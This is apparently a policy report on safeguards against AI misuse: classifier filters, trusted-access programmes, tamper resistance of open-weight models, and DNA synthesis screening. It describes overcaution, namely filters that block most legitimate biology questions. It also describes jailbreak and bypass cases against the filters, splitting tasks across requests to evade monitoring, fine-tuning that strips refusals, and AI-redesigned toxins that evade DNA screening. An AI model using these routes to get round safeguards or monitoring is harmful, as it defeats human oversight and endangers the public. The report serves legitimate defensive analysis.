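Fable 5's launch drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Biology was the most heavily restricted subject. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it chose to block almost all biology questions at first rather than hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

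Even a precise filter would have difficulty distinguishing professional biology from misuse, because some legitimate work requires the same steps. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

In August, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards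 can also create "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

In September, security researchers got more relief with Fable 5.1, whose hacking filters intervened about 60% less often per session than before. Part of the drop came from a rule change, which let the public model find software flaws but not build exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much better the filters had become at telling honest users from attackers. Anthropic's rule change was still reasonable on marginal-risk grounds, because anyone could already download GLM-5.3, which was good at finding flaws. Blocking the same help in Fable would have stopped fewer attackers than it had in June.

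In the invented example, a 60% cut would leave 2,000 false alarms and an 85% cut would leave 750, for the same ten harmful requests. Cuts of this size make the filter much less annoying, but specialists would still set off nearly all the alarms.

### How well filters withstand experts

The best published results come from tests of Fable 5's filters against hacking. Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful help. The researchers found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

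The British government's testers at UK AISI did better, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. This suggests that skilled people with more time might succeed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect and fix them before anyone uses them widely.

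Amazon researchers found a narrower weakness within days of the launch. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, although Anthropic was checking a criticism of its own product.

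Anthropic explains the episode with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the filter to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past it usually reaches only harmless material. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a stricter filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during routine programming.

Companies have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would consider how much a jailbreak lets users do that existing tools don't, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the technique. Such a scale would help governments avoid treating every bypass as an emergency. By September, further outside testing of Fable 5.1 had found no "critical-severity"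 jailbreak, according to Anthropic. This is a different standard from finding no universal jailbreak, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether the filters had improved.

### Trusted access for security work

Under trusted access, a company decides what to allow based partly on who the user is. It checks a user once, then relaxes the filters for that user's work. In the invented example, suppose vetted people send 8,000 of the 10,000 specialist requests. If the company stops filtering those requests, false alarms fall from 5,000 to about 1,000.

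Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October, and all three include Mythos models. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | What applicants must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity, a description of the work and, for organisations, basic account security | Two days |
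| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | An established testing team or firm, background checks and stricter security | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Authority to test such systems, and work that the tier below doesn't allow | None, because the US government helps with each review |

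Individuals prove their identity with a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Even in the highest tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

The rules favour established organisations. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. These requirements make it harder to get access through a fake company, but they also exclude new firms founded by experienced people. Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm can use its access to serve clients.

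OpenAI started its security programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes how the programme worked with GPT-5.5. Approved individuals and organisations got fewer refusals on defensive work. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised test attacks and required further approval. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. That last criterion probably helps well-known companies more than researchers working alone.

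Automated checks can also turn away people who should qualify. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that they had passed the identity check but were still rejected. Support staff reportedly could not escalate the case, although Anthropic's programme had approved the same person immediately. This is one unverified complaint, but refusing people without an appeal would be a serious flaw in a system that controls access to working tools.

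A company can also let customers benefit from a model without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, so a customer can't ask them to write an exploit. But a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an intruder, so the company still has to make sure customers scan only code they are entitled to test.

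### Trusted access for biology

The biology programmes are more restrictive, and OpenAI's accept only organisations. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Customers had to do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in June.

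OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, neither of which users can get just by buying a subscription. The Discovery level covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and analysing data. The Research level includes the stronger GPT-6 version and requires a separate review. University laboratories in the United States can apply through an academic plan, while those elsewhere need an institutional agreement with OpenAI.

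OpenAI has a separate programme that relaxes the safeguards on its ordinary models for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a named person who watches for misuse by insiders and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end access whenever it judges that safety requires it. A large drug company already has staff to do this monitoring and reporting, but a three-person start-up may not, and a biologist without an institution can't apply.

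Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its own programme for life scientists. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organisations. By November, researchers could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These programmes give two companies a lot of influence over who can do advanced research with AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators or independent bodies set the levels of access instead. That would reduce the companies' conflict of interest, though a public body could be slow or favour established institutions.

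### Resold accounts and divided tasks

A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, because its filters are looser. OpenAI forbids approved users from reselling or sharing their access, and Anthropic removes firms that serve customers without permission. A company can enforce such terms only when it notices a violation.

Technical rules give better protection against stolen logins. Anthropic makes approved organisations replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will have to stop using long-lived keys. These rules don't stop an approved employee from misusing the account, so both companies also want background checks or other controls on insiders for sensitive work.

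A user may need no special access to do a harmful job if they divide it into parts that look innocent. A filter that examines one exchange at a time can miss the purpose of the whole job. Anthropic says it keeps records for 30 days partly because of attacks spread over many requests. The 2025 espionage campaign divided its work this way until its sustained activity exposed it.

Monitoring works less well when someone spreads the work over several accounts, and companies can't see requests sent to their competitors. They can share information about suspicious users, but usually do so after one of them has noticed something. A patient user with a small task is therefore harder to catch than a group attacking 30 organisations. Identity checks help by connecting the accounts, if each account really belongs to the person who opened it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version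 of its application form, says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

### The limits of self-reporting

Most public knowledge about these controls comes from the companies that run them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, by David Stiefel, praised Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 for documenting real attempts at misuse, including in biology. Stiefel found it encouraging that the company detected and disrupted the activity in every case. But companies report only the misuse they catch, so the report would look the same even if the safeguards missed most attempts.

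Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and described them as its most notable and novel ones. A fuller count of banned accounts would be hard to interpret too, because a rise could mean more misuse or better detection.

The companies also have a commercial reason to describe their safeguards as strong, and some outside judgements reach the public through them. For example, Anthropic itself reported CAISI's view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The company has also published unflattering results, including UK AISI's progress and the extra false alarms, which makes its account more credible.

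Independent testers know how many harmful requests they sent, so they can count how many got through, which a company can't do from its records alone.

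## Can a downloadable model be made hard to misuse?

Developers can make an open-weight model harder to misuse, but no published protection reliably holds against a skilled attacker who has the right data. The most durable method so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In the two cases where researchers worked out the cost of reversing this, it was less than $100 of computing. Developers therefore have their best chance to prevent misuse before they release the weights.

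### What disappears on release

A hosted model's filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans run on the provider's computers, so they don't come with a downloaded copy. A host can also label text and images as AI-made, but someone running a private copy doesn't have to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that the lack of labels makes disinformation harder to trace.

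A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals, but users can remove them by changing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have made thousands of versions of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. Users can also weaken refusals by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task. Some models refuse little to begin with. An independent evaluation in 2026 found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused few weapons-related requests. A company hosting such a model could add a filter, but a person running a downloaded copy faces no safeguard other than the model's own refusals.

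The developer also can't recall a flawed model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company restored the previous version. It could not do that for copies already downloaded of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

A protection that stops most users fails for everyone once one skilled person breaks it and shares the modified model, because modified copies spread as easily as the original. For the very largest models, Tse and colleagues think this danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying those models takes a lot of hardware and expertise.

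### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safety training tends to hide what a model has already learned without erasing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the model from learning about biological threats in the first place. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered out text related to those threats. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more selective version had a second AI model review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

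On questions asked without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not suffer. The team then attacked the models by training them further on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand.

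The models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example in a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can explain a paper that its user couldn't follow alone. The experiment was also limited to small, fairly weak models and harmless stand-in questions.

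Ten thousand steps is not much work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that the data would be the real obstacle. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 making the stand-in material and its test questions, and dangerous material would take rarer expertise. On that argument, filtering protects best against novices, who can't assemble the data, as long as no one who can assemble it publishes a restored model.

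Three studies in 2026 tried to improve the method or test it elsewhere. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to do anything dangerous. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering words and phrases also made the model slightly worse at biology, the neighbouring subject.

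Rathi and Radford also addressed the worry that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, their filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, seemingly because it had learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar.

In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during training, it pushed the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. A billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a 20-fold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used in the model's original training.

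Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI and SecureBio, tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. Developers of open biological tools such as Evo 2 already rely on this method. The team left viral proteins out of the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. As the filtered models grew, they gained only 36% of the usual improvement at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some other families. Restoring the lost abilities cost at most $80 of computing. Data may also be less of an obstacle to restoring them than it is for language models, because biologists share so many sequences openly.

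### Protecting a model after training

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. It also stopped the model from using dangerous text supplied by the user, which filtering could not do, so the two methods work well together. But the effect of circuit breaking wore off quickly when the team trained the model further, even on unrelated encyclopedia articles. No combination of methods withstood the strongest attack the team tried.

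Some tamper-resistant training methods try to make later harmful training ineffective, for instance by simulating an attack and training the model to resist it. Others try to make the model useless if anyone tampers with it. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of harmful training. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

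Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, explain why the first reports look so much better. The developer must choose a defence before release, usually after testing it against an attack of fixed length, while the attacker can decide later how long to continue. The team reviewed 15 defences and tested six of them on four models. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. One defence still kept harmfulness low on one of the models, but most of the others only delayed the attacker. Some attacks also damaged the model's general ability, making it less useful to an attacker.

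### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking or persuasion

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. Detailed facts about a pathogen appear in a small share of documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily infer the facts. But it can still produce rude text by combining ordinary words. Other researchers who removed toxic text from their training data found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

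Hacking is closer to a general ability than to a set of facts. A model can't repair programs without knowledge of how they fail, so removing that knowledge would make it worse at programming and defence. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking, the model barely improved. Most of its remaining failures had little to do with security and came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Fixing those faults to improve ordinary programming will also make a model better at hacking. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skill after its base model was finished, when there was no dangerous text left to filter out. Casper and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether filtering could limit hacking without weakening defence.

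Persuasion is even harder to separate from useful abilities. In the experiments described earlier, models persuaded people mainly by producing many relevant facts and claims, which is also what people want from a model that explains a policy or drafts a complaint. A developer could remove all known propaganda from the training data and still have a model that argues just as well.

Even in biology the separation isn't clean, as the slight loss in Rathi and Radford's model suggests.

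### Testing the worst version an attacker could make

If a determined attacker can undo a model's protections, a test of the model as released is a poor guide to the risk. The developer has to estimate what the model could do after someone has tried hard to make it dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then made one version of gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology, and another as capable as they could in hacking.

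They compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
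| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek |
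| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add only a little to the biological abilities already available to anyone, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss would add, because the team had put less effort into making the rival models dangerous. They might still have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because their training data were limited and they did not put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

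OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. The company removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without those cuts. Halving the data evidently does much less than removing nearly all of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to the open-weight models that other companies had already released. If DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had kept their models private, gpt-oss would have had the same scores but would have looked like a large step for open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of small steps could still add up to a high or critical level of risk, so they say developers must also consider absolute risk.

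Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's reasoning as "based on a moving target" and carried out without external oversight. The second criticism is fair of the decision, since OpenAI chose for itself how much added risk was acceptable, but less fair of the measurements, since SecureBio took part in some of the tests. OpenAI did more than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

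### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. During that time it can watch how people misuse the model, let outsiders test it, and still cancel the release or change the model, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that more capable models should pass stricter tests before each step towards openness. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, argue that a company planning to publish the weights should act on warning signs at a lower level of ability, because it will have no later safeguards to fall back on.

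Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers and let users download the rest, which Casper and colleagues describe as a possible intermediate step. But the constant exchange of data between the two parts slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

A hosted trial can't reveal everything that people will do with a modified copy, and an attacker can wait for the weights. The trial also helps only if the developer is willing to act on the results. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that the weights came out days after the institutes published their finding that its safeguards failed. Kimi K3's planned hosted stage lasted only 11 days, far less than large organisations typically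 need to install a patch.

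## Can misuse be stopped outside the model?

Controls outside the model can stop some misuse, and they work best where an attacker has to buy something physical from a small industry. Someone planning a biological attack needs genetic material or a live pathogen, an intruder needs servers, and a propagandist needs an audience. The people who supply these things can refuse, even when the attacker uses a downloaded model that answers any request. In the invented example from the first section, making materials almost unobtainable cut the expected successes with AI from three to 0.0006.

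### How DNA suppliers check an order

Biologists routinely order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. DNA synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before shipping. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the history of screening from 2002, when scientists first made a virus chemically. Screening began as a private initiative, and by the mid-2000s private groups had written software for suppliers to use voluntarily.

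In the sequence check, software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, so a specialist may have to judge whether a match is dangerous. In the customer check, the supplier finds out who the buyer is and whether the work is genuine, so a vaccine laboratory can still buy a sequence that the software flags. American guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* recommends that suppliers verify everyone who will receive a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer.

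*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that screening varies a lot between DNA suppliers. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus, and 36 suppliers shipped them. A supplier also can't normally see what a customer has bought elsewhere. Some laboratories make DNA on site with their own benchtop synthesisers, so no outside company sees the order. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that screening also misses people who alter existing DNA instead of having it made.

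Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets targets for 2030. The organisation, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% screen, that each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that a buyer picks suppliers at random:

*chance that one supplier refuses = 80% × 90% = 72%*

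*chance that three suppliers all refuse = 72% × 72% × 72% ≈ 37%*

A buyer who can keep trying will probably succeed by the third attempt. Screening is much stronger if the first refusal is also reported to the police. Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers and governments to limit what they disclose, so that a bad actor can't work out which companies might let an order through.

### The Wittmann study

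The sequence check relies largely on resemblance to known threats, and AI design tools can reduce that resemblance. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, they asked whether such tools could redesign toxic proteins to escape screening while keeping their structure and possibly their function. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that virtually all the redesigned sequences in an early trial passed screening at four DNA companies. A US National Security Council biosecurity official read the draft paper and advised the team against distributing it.

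The team privately told the makers of the screening software about the flaw, as security researchers do, and then worked with them on a larger test and a fix. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four screening systems on more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins, and thousands got through. Several of the software makers then updated their systems. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the project, reports that the updated systems detected an average of 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

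There are other gaps besides the remaining 3%. That figure is an average, so some systems did worse. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would have been toxic, or whether the team, relying on predictions, counted the right ones. All the redesigned proteins also started from known threats. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to recognise dangerous proteins that nobody has invented yet. The software would have no known threat to compare these with, so it would have to predict what they do.

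The project is still one of the better examples of defenders fixing a weakness before it became public. The updates were in use by December 2024, and the paper came out in *Science* in October 2025. The process took far longer than the four to seven months open-weight models take to catch up at hacking, so defenders can't count on having as much time to fix the next weakness.

Publishing everything would have given attackers a ready-made set of sequences to try. The team published its main findings but gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. Researchers must apply for access, and IBBIS reviews their identity, affiliation and purpose. The data are tiered, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. Microsoft describes the arrangement as part of "a modified approach to peer review".

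Tiered release lets other scientists check the result and improve the software without making the data public. A skilled person with similar design tools could still repeat much of the work, so it mainly stops people who could use the sequences but not produce them. Shevlane and Dafoe expected this group to gain most from publication.

### The law on screening

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The United States has come closest. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy to replace a 2024 framework that the president had ordered agencies to revise or replace.

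Under the new U.S. policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software verified by NIST, the American standards agency. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

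The 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, NIST will test suppliers and their software, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

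The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) argues that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Esvelt also criticised the 50-nucleotide threshold, and Sentinel Bio thinks technical advances have made it unsafe to screen only longer pieces. Gronvall noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages makers to buy back old ones. 王 reported that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for it.

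Two bills in Congress would cover private buyers too. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter calling for mandatory screening, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This is easy for AI companies to support because other firms would do the checking. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. A law would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

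Britain has had voluntary guidance on screening since October 2024. In July 2026, the UK government promised in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) to decide within a year whether to make screening a legal duty. A month later, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering amending existing law.

The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025. According to the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, national screening rules differ or don't exist. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and it has not become law. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, which Britain currently has, with conditions on public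 funding, which the United States is introducing, and a duty on all suppliers to screen.

American rules may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the American market, as Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, but companies that don't sell there would not have that incentive. Rules can also go out of date. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) warns that governments could make resemblance-based screening compulsory just as AI becomes able to evade it. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences and to require a review of the rules every two years. Both measures would reduce that risk.

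### Biological data, design tools and automated laboratories

Governments and scientists can also restrict the data that make design tools useful. Britain has published guidance for organisations that hold large collections of genomic data, and plans to review whether to make it law. Such controls can do little about data that are already public, such as the protein sequences that would let an attacker cheaply undo the filtering of a protein model. Restrictions therefore make most sense for hazardous results that nobody has published yet.

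Developers can host a powerful design tool and choose its users, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaProteo. The company has also built a prototype called SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). A DNA supplier could use the mark to recognise a design from a responsible developer. The supplier could conclude little from an unmarked sequence, because it could come from nature, a human designer or an open tool that adds no mark.

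Automated laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, have more information about a customer's plans than DNA suppliers do. They may see the whole experiment, so their staff can judge whether it fits the customer's stated purpose. Staff could check the organisation, the person responsible and the planned work, and refer unusual requests to a biologist. But a laboratory that lets an AI agent accept jobs without human review would lose much of this advantage.

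These checks are at an early stage. In November 2026, Sentinel Bio announced a programme to secure automated laboratories, contract research companies and supplies of biological materials against misuse. It admits that nobody yet knows how to design effective safeguards across the whole supply chain without obstructing legitimate work. It also wants better ways to pass warning signs to the police, because a customer refused by one laboratory may go to another.

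### Cloud accounts and criminal servers

Hackers rent much of what they need, including servers to control infected computers and, increasingly, chips to run AI models. A cloud company can check a customer's identity and payment details, limit new accounts and investigate complaints. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

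These checks could matter most for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 is far too big for an ordinary computer, so a small criminal group would probably have to rent the chips to run it. But a provider that respects its customers' privacy may not know which model they are running, or why. People can also avoid the checks by running smaller models on hardware they buy themselves. Identity checks also fail when an attacker takes over an honest customer's account, as Storm-0940 did in the attacks of autumn 2026.

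Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, want criminal customers and ignore complaints and police requests, so asking them to check identities is pointless. Governments can instead cut them off from banks and business partners. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on one such host, Russia's Media Land, in November 2025.

Police and technology companies can also disrupt an operation by seizing the servers and web addresses it depends on, though the effect is often temporary. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of the network behind Emotet, malware that criminals used to gain access to computers for other attacks, but Emotet was back by November. In May 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 web addresses used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords, and researchers saw it recovering within weeks.

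Criminals lose money, customers and trust even when a disruption is temporary. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments to hackers fell by 35% in 2024, a year of major police action against ransomware gangs. Victims had also become less willing to pay, so police action doesn't account for the whole fall.

Removing a tool's code achieves less than seizing the servers behind an operation, because anyone with a copy can start again. GitHub's removal of the hacking tool ARTEX may have slowed its spread but didn't stop it.

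### Labels, account removals and disclosure

Provenance labels are meant to tell people where a picture, recording or video came from. One kind, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. That record is lost if someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips it out during uploading. Another kind hides a watermark in the content itself, which is harder to lose by accident.

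Platforms often don't show the label even when they could. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and it did so in the video's description. People running open-weight models can leave labels off, so a missing label is no evidence that a video is real.

Labels that people do see have a modest effect, and it isn't always the intended one. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people were less inclined to believe and share headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Labels also can't help with deception that doesn't depend on AI-made media, such as the Russian operation's school event in Peru.

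Removing accounts deals with deception regardless of how the operators made their material. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues found in a 2024 *Nature* paper that less misinformation then circulated on the site, including among people who had followed the banned accounts. The end of the election dispute may explain part of the drop. The banned accounts also belonged largely to domestic users with real followings, which are harder to replace than fake profiles.

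Organised foreign operations recover more easily. Meta first removed Doppelganger, a Russian network that imitated real news sites, in 2022 and was still blocking its new accounts and websites two years later. The people behind DC Weekly and the International Burke Institute also carried on after they were exposed. Repeated removals still make it harder for an operation to keep an audience, but they don't stop the spread of a story that a newspaper or politician has already picked up.

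Disclosure rules require people to say when they have used AI or who paid for an advertisement. They work only on people who can be identified and have something to lose. American campaigns meet both conditions, yet most of the AI videos found in the 2026 midterms carried no notice. Better enforcement could change that, but a fine for leaving off a label won't deter a foreign intelligence service that already hides its identity.

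### How many suppliers must cooperate

| Field | Who has to cooperate | Roughly how many | What happens if one refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Makers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines | Dozens to a few hundred companies | A buyer who finds the exception can avoid screening |
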